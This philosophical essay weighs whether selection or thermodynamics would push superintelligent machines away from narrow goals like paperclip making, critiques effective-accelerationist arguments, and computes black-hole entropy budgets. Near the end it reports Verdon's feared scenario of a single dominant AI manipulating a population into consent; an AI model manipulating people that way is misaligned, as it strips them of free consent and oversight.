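Suppose two lineages of machines begin with equal mass and grow without getting in each other's way. Having a narrow goal slows the growth of one lineage by a fraction ε. While its rival doubles n times, the narrow lineage doubles only (1 − ε)n times, so the ratio of its mass to its rival's is

2^((1 − ε)n) / 2ⁿ = 2^(−εn)

The ratio halves every 1/ε doublings. If the competition went on forever, any penalty would eventually make the narrow lineage negligible beside its rival. But the observable universe contains roughly 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter, so a lineage that starts with one kilogram can double only log₂ 10⁵³ ≈ 176 times before it has used that much.

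| Growth penalty (ε) | Mass relative to the rival's after 176 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.57% | 50% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.0005% |

Selection hardly matters with a penalty of 0.1%, but with a penalty of 5% the rival ends up with more than 400 times as much as the narrow lineage. Even then, if its rival left it alone, the narrow lineage would have about 2 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms (the mass of 10²⁰ Suns) to turn into paperclips.

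Exponential growth would probably end long before the 176th doubling. Machines can't travel faster than light, so a lineage spreading through space at a steady speed can claim a volume that grows only with the cube of time. If the two lineages set off in opposite directions and the narrow one travels 5% more slowly, it will have claimed 86% as much space (0.95³) at any given time. This ignores the expansion of the universe, but it shows that a penalty that matters greatly during exponential growth may matter much less afterwards.

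However, selection can continue after all the matter has been claimed. Bacteria in a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients keep dividing, but their number stays about the same because the flow carries some away. If agents can keep taking over one another's matter, there may be far more than 176 generations. After 10,000 generations, a penalty of 0.1% per generation would leave the narrow lineage with 0.1% as much as its rival. The case for selection is therefore much stronger if advanced agents can't defend what they hold, which depends on how easy attack is relative to defence.

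### How large is the penalty?

The energy needed to store a goal is far too small to affect the competition. If an agent rewrote a one-megabyte goal at the Landauer bound every time it used a paperclip's worth of energy, its relative mass would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ doublings to fall by half. Any penalty large enough to affect the outcome would have to come from how the agent thinks and how much energy it uses to guard its goal.

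Yudkowsky's version of strong orthogonality allows such a penalty. He would accept a 5% loss of efficiency. If growth were proportional to efficiency of thought, a paperclip maximizer with that loss would have 0.2% of its rival's mass after 176 doublings. So he could be right that paperclip maximizers need not be inefficient by his standard, even if Lumpenspace is right that they would lose.

The penalty could also be negative. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that full generality takes an impractical amount of resources, and that an agent built for a particular goal can save effort by not learning about features of the world that don't affect that goal. A narrow agent might therefore grow faster than one that tried to understand everything, but it would risk missing something that later turned out to be useful. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the agent's environment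 changes.

Lumpenspace says it would count against his view if increasingly capable AI models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. It would also count against his view if agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimize for intelligence in complex environments.

An experimenter could estimate ε more directly by giving two otherwise identical self-improving programs different final goals and the same supply of energy, and comparing how fast they grow. After 20 doublings, a penalty of 5% would leave one program half the size of the other, which would be easy to see. A penalty of 0.1% would leave it only 1.4% smaller, and the experimenter would need many repetitions to tell that difference from chance.

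## Would a superintelligence take the universe's rising entropy as its goal?

Natural selection could spread a goal among machines that knew nothing about thermodynamics, but a superintelligence would understand the subject well. It might work out that the universe's entropy is rising and decide to help increase it, as effective accelerationists recommend that people do. If physics gives people a reason to do this, a sufficiently intelligent machine should discover the same reason.

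### The accelerationist case

According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of this bias, and intelligence as a faster form of adaptation that lets living things find resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that steers energy toward growth. They conclude that people should speed up the process and stop trying to control it from the top. They feel no special loyalty to biology, and they expect intelligence to move onto other materials as it spreads to the stars.

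Guillaume Verdon, known as "Beff Jezos", is a Canadian physicist who used to work on quantum computing and now runs a company that designs energy-efficient AI hardware. In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the Manifold podcast, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he called progress inevitable and tied it to the "generalized second law of thermodynamics". He also proposed measuring what is good by the capture of free energy. He prefers this measure to happiness because physicists can define it, whereas he doubts that suffering is an objective quantity. For a whole civilisation, the measure becomes the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. His advice to a gifted young person was to find the work that would most help humanity move up that scale.

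Other writers put the claim more strongly. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) calls climbing the Kardashev scale "not optional or cultural" but the thermodynamic path of any technological biosphere that lasts. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes the growth of complex systems as a physical imperative and therefore rejects any slowing of AI.

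### From a trend to a goal

The second law holds whatever people do, so following the will of the universe must mean more than obeying that law. There has to be some tendency that people can strengthen or resist.

Verdon told Manifold that people can't stop progress, but also that some can choose not to accept it, and that others will then leave them behind. These claims are consistent if he means that some group will always keep growing, which is a claim about selection. His slogan, "accelerate or die", is then a warning to anyone who wants a share in the future. But a warning gives a reason to act only to agents who care about the outcome. A paperclip maximizer might well heed this one and accelerate, because it has to survive to make paperclips, but its goal would still be to make paperclips.

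David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin telling their readers what ought to be. His complaint is partly about logic, since a conclusion about what ought to be doesn't follow from premises that only describe the world. An argument that a superintelligence should increase entropy because the universe's entropy is rising therefore needs the further premise that one ought to promote whatever the universe tends toward, and no measurement of entropy could establish that premise.

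A reader made the objection more bluntly in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, describing a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her. An accelerationist could reply that tumours and decay are not the tendency they mean. But a tumour is also matter that captures free energy and copies itself. To side with the patient, the accelerationist needs some standard besides energy capture, or must argue that curing her would capture more energy in the long run, which seems a poor reason to cure anyone.

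If Qian is right that evidence can correct an agent's beliefs but not its goals, greater intelligence would not by itself lead an agent to adopt rising entropy as its goal. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would use the forecast of a cold, dark future to plan its production. Only an agent that already wanted to follow the universe's main trend would find something new to pursue by studying cosmology, and it would still have to decide which trend that was. Entropy is rising, but the supply of free energy is also shrinking, distant galaxies are moving apart, and stars form more slowly than they did ten billion years ago.

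Some moral realists answer Hume by arguing that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that goodness might turn out to be a natural property, much as water turned out to be H₂O. Nobody could have deduced water's composition from the meaning of the word, so the lack of a deduction from "is" to "ought" doesn't prove that goodness is something other than the capture of free energy. Verdon offers the kind of evidence needed to argue that the two are the same. He suggests that pleasure and pain are an organism's noisy estimates of its chances of persisting, in which case a direct measure of persistence would improve on both.

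The suggestion explains why burns hurt, but it explains less well why we should relieve a dying patient's severe pain. Morphine won't lengthen her life, and her pain no longer warns her of anything she can avoid, yet relieving it seems as clearly good as anything is. If someone denied that it was good, the dispute would be about ethics, and neither side could settle it by citing the second law. A moral realist who expects machines to converge must also show that any intelligent mind that recognised the moral fact would act on it.

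*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is also unclear about what free energy should become. Near the beginning, matter converts it to entropy, but in the passage about the will of the universe, civilisations convert it to "utility at grander and grander scales". Unlike entropy, which is a physical quantity, utility is always utility for somebody. An agent that used all the starlight of a galaxy, about 10³⁷ watts, to smelt iron could in principle make three-quarters of the Sun's mass in paperclips every second, for as long as the ore lasted. It would be at the top of the Kardashev scale and, by its own standard, would be producing utility on a grand scale.

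Jezos and bayeslord seem to want more than capturing free energy. They tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They support this only with a conjecture that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. If capturing free energy were all that mattered, nobody would need this reassurance, since an unconscious machine can capture it too.

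### Where the entropy is

Suppose that a superintelligence did adopt rising entropy as its final goal. It would soon notice that civilisations produce hardly any.

The generalised second law, which Verdon cites, is the version that counts the entropy of black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from inside which nothing escapes. The radius of the horizon is proportional to the mass, so the entropy grows with the square of the mass:

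S = 4πGkM²/ħc ≈ 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ (M/M☉)² k

M is the mass of the black hole, M☉ is the mass of the Sun, G is the gravitational constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light.

*A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) combines this formula with surveys of the number and masses of black holes to produce an inventory of the universe's entropy. The table lists the main entries.

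| Component | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon (counted separately) | 2.6 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 5.9 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Photons | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos from the early universe | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ |

Light that sets out today from beyond the cosmic event horizon, about 17 billion light years away, will never reach us. Physicists assign this horizon an entropy by the same area rule. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) recalculated it as 2.99 × 10¹²² k from newer measurements of the expansion, assuming that dark energy stays constant forever.

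Excluding the horizon, black holes hold all but about one part in 3 × 10¹⁴ of the total entropy. The figure for supermassive black holes could be wrong by a factor of two. Nobody knows how to assign an entropy to gravity in general, so the inventory omits any gravitational entropy in clumps of matter that have not become black holes. But neither uncertainty would bring starlight near the top of the list. Profumo and colleagues put the entropy of all the light that stars and glowing galactic centres have left in space at 2.3 × 10⁸⁷ k.

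Black holes lead by so much because they are extremely cold, and a joule of heat adds more entropy to a colder body. A black hole of 100 million solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ kelvin. According to *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026), around ten billion years ago, when black holes and stars were both near their most active, black holes processed about three-quarters as much energy as stars radiated. But dust re-emitted much of the starlight at around 35 kelvin, so each joule that entered a large black hole produced nearly 6 × 10¹⁶ times as much entropy as a joule re-emitted by the dust.

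### Feeding black holes

Take two black holes of three solar masses each, which is about as small as black holes left by stars are thought to be. Each has an entropy of 9 × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k. If they merge without losing any mass, the result has six solar masses, and the entropy rises by

(36 − 9 − 9) × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k

Real mergers of this kind give off roughly 5% of the mass as gravitational waves. That would leave 5.7 solar masses and reduce the gain to about 1.5 × 10⁷⁸ k.

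Now imagine a civilisation that captures all the starlight of a galaxy and releases it as heat at the temperature of the background radiation. Its entropy production is

10³⁷ W ÷ 2.7 K ≈ 3.7 × 10³⁶ J/K each second

which is about 8.5 × 10⁶⁶ k a year. To match the merger, the civilisation would have to keep going for

1.9 × 10⁷⁸ ÷ 8.5 × 10⁶⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹ years

or 1.8 × 10¹¹ years after allowing for the gravitational waves. Either figure is more than ten times the present age of the universe, and the collision itself takes less than a second.

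Dropping a one-gram paperclip into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has a mass of about 4.3 million suns, would increase entropy by 6 × 10²⁷ joules per kelvin. An agent that turned a megawatt of sunlight into heat at 300 kelvin would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ years to produce as much entropy.

An agent that wanted as much entropy as possible would therefore feed black holes. It would need machines to move matter and minds to direct them, but it would have no use for cities, markets or other minds. It would also try to prevent stars from forming. Izaurieta and colleagues consider a cloud of gas with 100,000 times the mass of the Sun. If the whole cloud collapses into one black hole, it produces 1.05 × 10⁸⁷ k of entropy. If it breaks up into stars that shine for ten billion years, it produces only about 3 × 10⁷⁰ k, even on generous assumptions. Gas that cools efficiently breaks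 into pieces, so a cloud collapses whole only if it can't cool efficiently. The agent would want to keep such clouds warm, and no planets like ours would form in them.

Real gas clouds nearly always make stars. Izaurieta and colleagues find that the universe's entropy production peaked roughly eight to ten billion years ago and has since fallen to around a third or a quarter of that peak. If ordinary matter had collapsed into the largest black holes that could have formed one second after the Big Bang, the universe would already have had five times its present entropy.

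This history is hard to reconcile with a general principle that entropy is produced as fast as possible. It counts against *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, which proposes that such a principle forces civilisations up the Kardashev scale. Izaurieta and colleagues allow that a narrower principle might be defensible, provided its supporters state its conditions before looking at the data. Their estimates of early black hole growth are uncertain by factors of ten or more, but the gaps they rely on are much larger.

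The agent would also have to decide whether to count the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, which is growing by about 5 × 10¹¹¹ k a year as the universe expands. If it did, the contribution from black holes would be negligible, and the agent would have almost nothing to do because the expansion happens without it. If it left the horizon out, it would spend its existence gathering stars into black holes. The second law holds under either method of counting, so the agent couldn't use the law to choose between them. Izaurieta and colleagues conclude that a cosmic "goal" that depends on what is counted can't be a robust principle of physics, and this seems right whether or not the details of their model hold up.

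### Growth as the aim

Accelerationists would say that feeding black holes is not their goal. Verdon told Manifold that he wants to maximize the free energy that civilisation captures and uses for its own upkeep and growth. A black hole doesn't use energy to keep anything alive, so feeding one for its own sake would not count. Growth is also reasonable to want, since hospitals run on energy and, as Verdon points out, an advanced civilisation could protect itself from an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant one.

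But under this answer, the aim no longer comes from the second law. Matter that spirals toward a black hole can heat up and radiate around a tenth of its mass as energy before the rest falls in. A growing civilisation would build collectors to catch that radiation, because fusing hydrogen releases less than a hundredth of its mass as energy. An entropy maximizer would try to drop the matter straight in, so that the black hole gained the last tenth too and its entropy rose by about 11% more. Both would obey the second law, so a preference for collecting the energy must come from something else.

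Verdon's own measures can also conflict. He speaks of maximizing energy capture, persistence and intelligence, and he calls more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". Suppose one civilisation uses 10²⁰ watts for a million years and another uses 10¹⁷ watts for ten billion years. The first ranks higher on the Kardashev scale, but the second lasts 10,000 times as long and uses ten times as much energy in total. Verdon calculates intelligence as a civilisation's power multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and he hopes to make hardware 10,000 times more efficient. With that hardware, a civilisation could do all its present thinking on a ten-thousandth of the power. Thermodynamics would permit it either to save the remaining energy and last longer or to use that energy to think more.

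*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* has a similar difficulty. It defends faster AI development by arguing that open systems naturally evolve to dissipate as much energy as possible, but then recommends advanced AI because it could greatly reduce civilisation's waste heat. Reducing waste heat may be an excellent aim, but it doesn't follow a tendency to produce more of it.

When Hsu asked Verdon what future he wanted to avoid, Verdon described a world government with a single dominant AI that manipulated the population into consenting to anything. He said he would rather die than let that happen. He objected that such a regime would stifle progress and that it would be "no way to live". If the regime captured more free energy than a free society could, his objection about progress would no longer hold, but his other objection still would.
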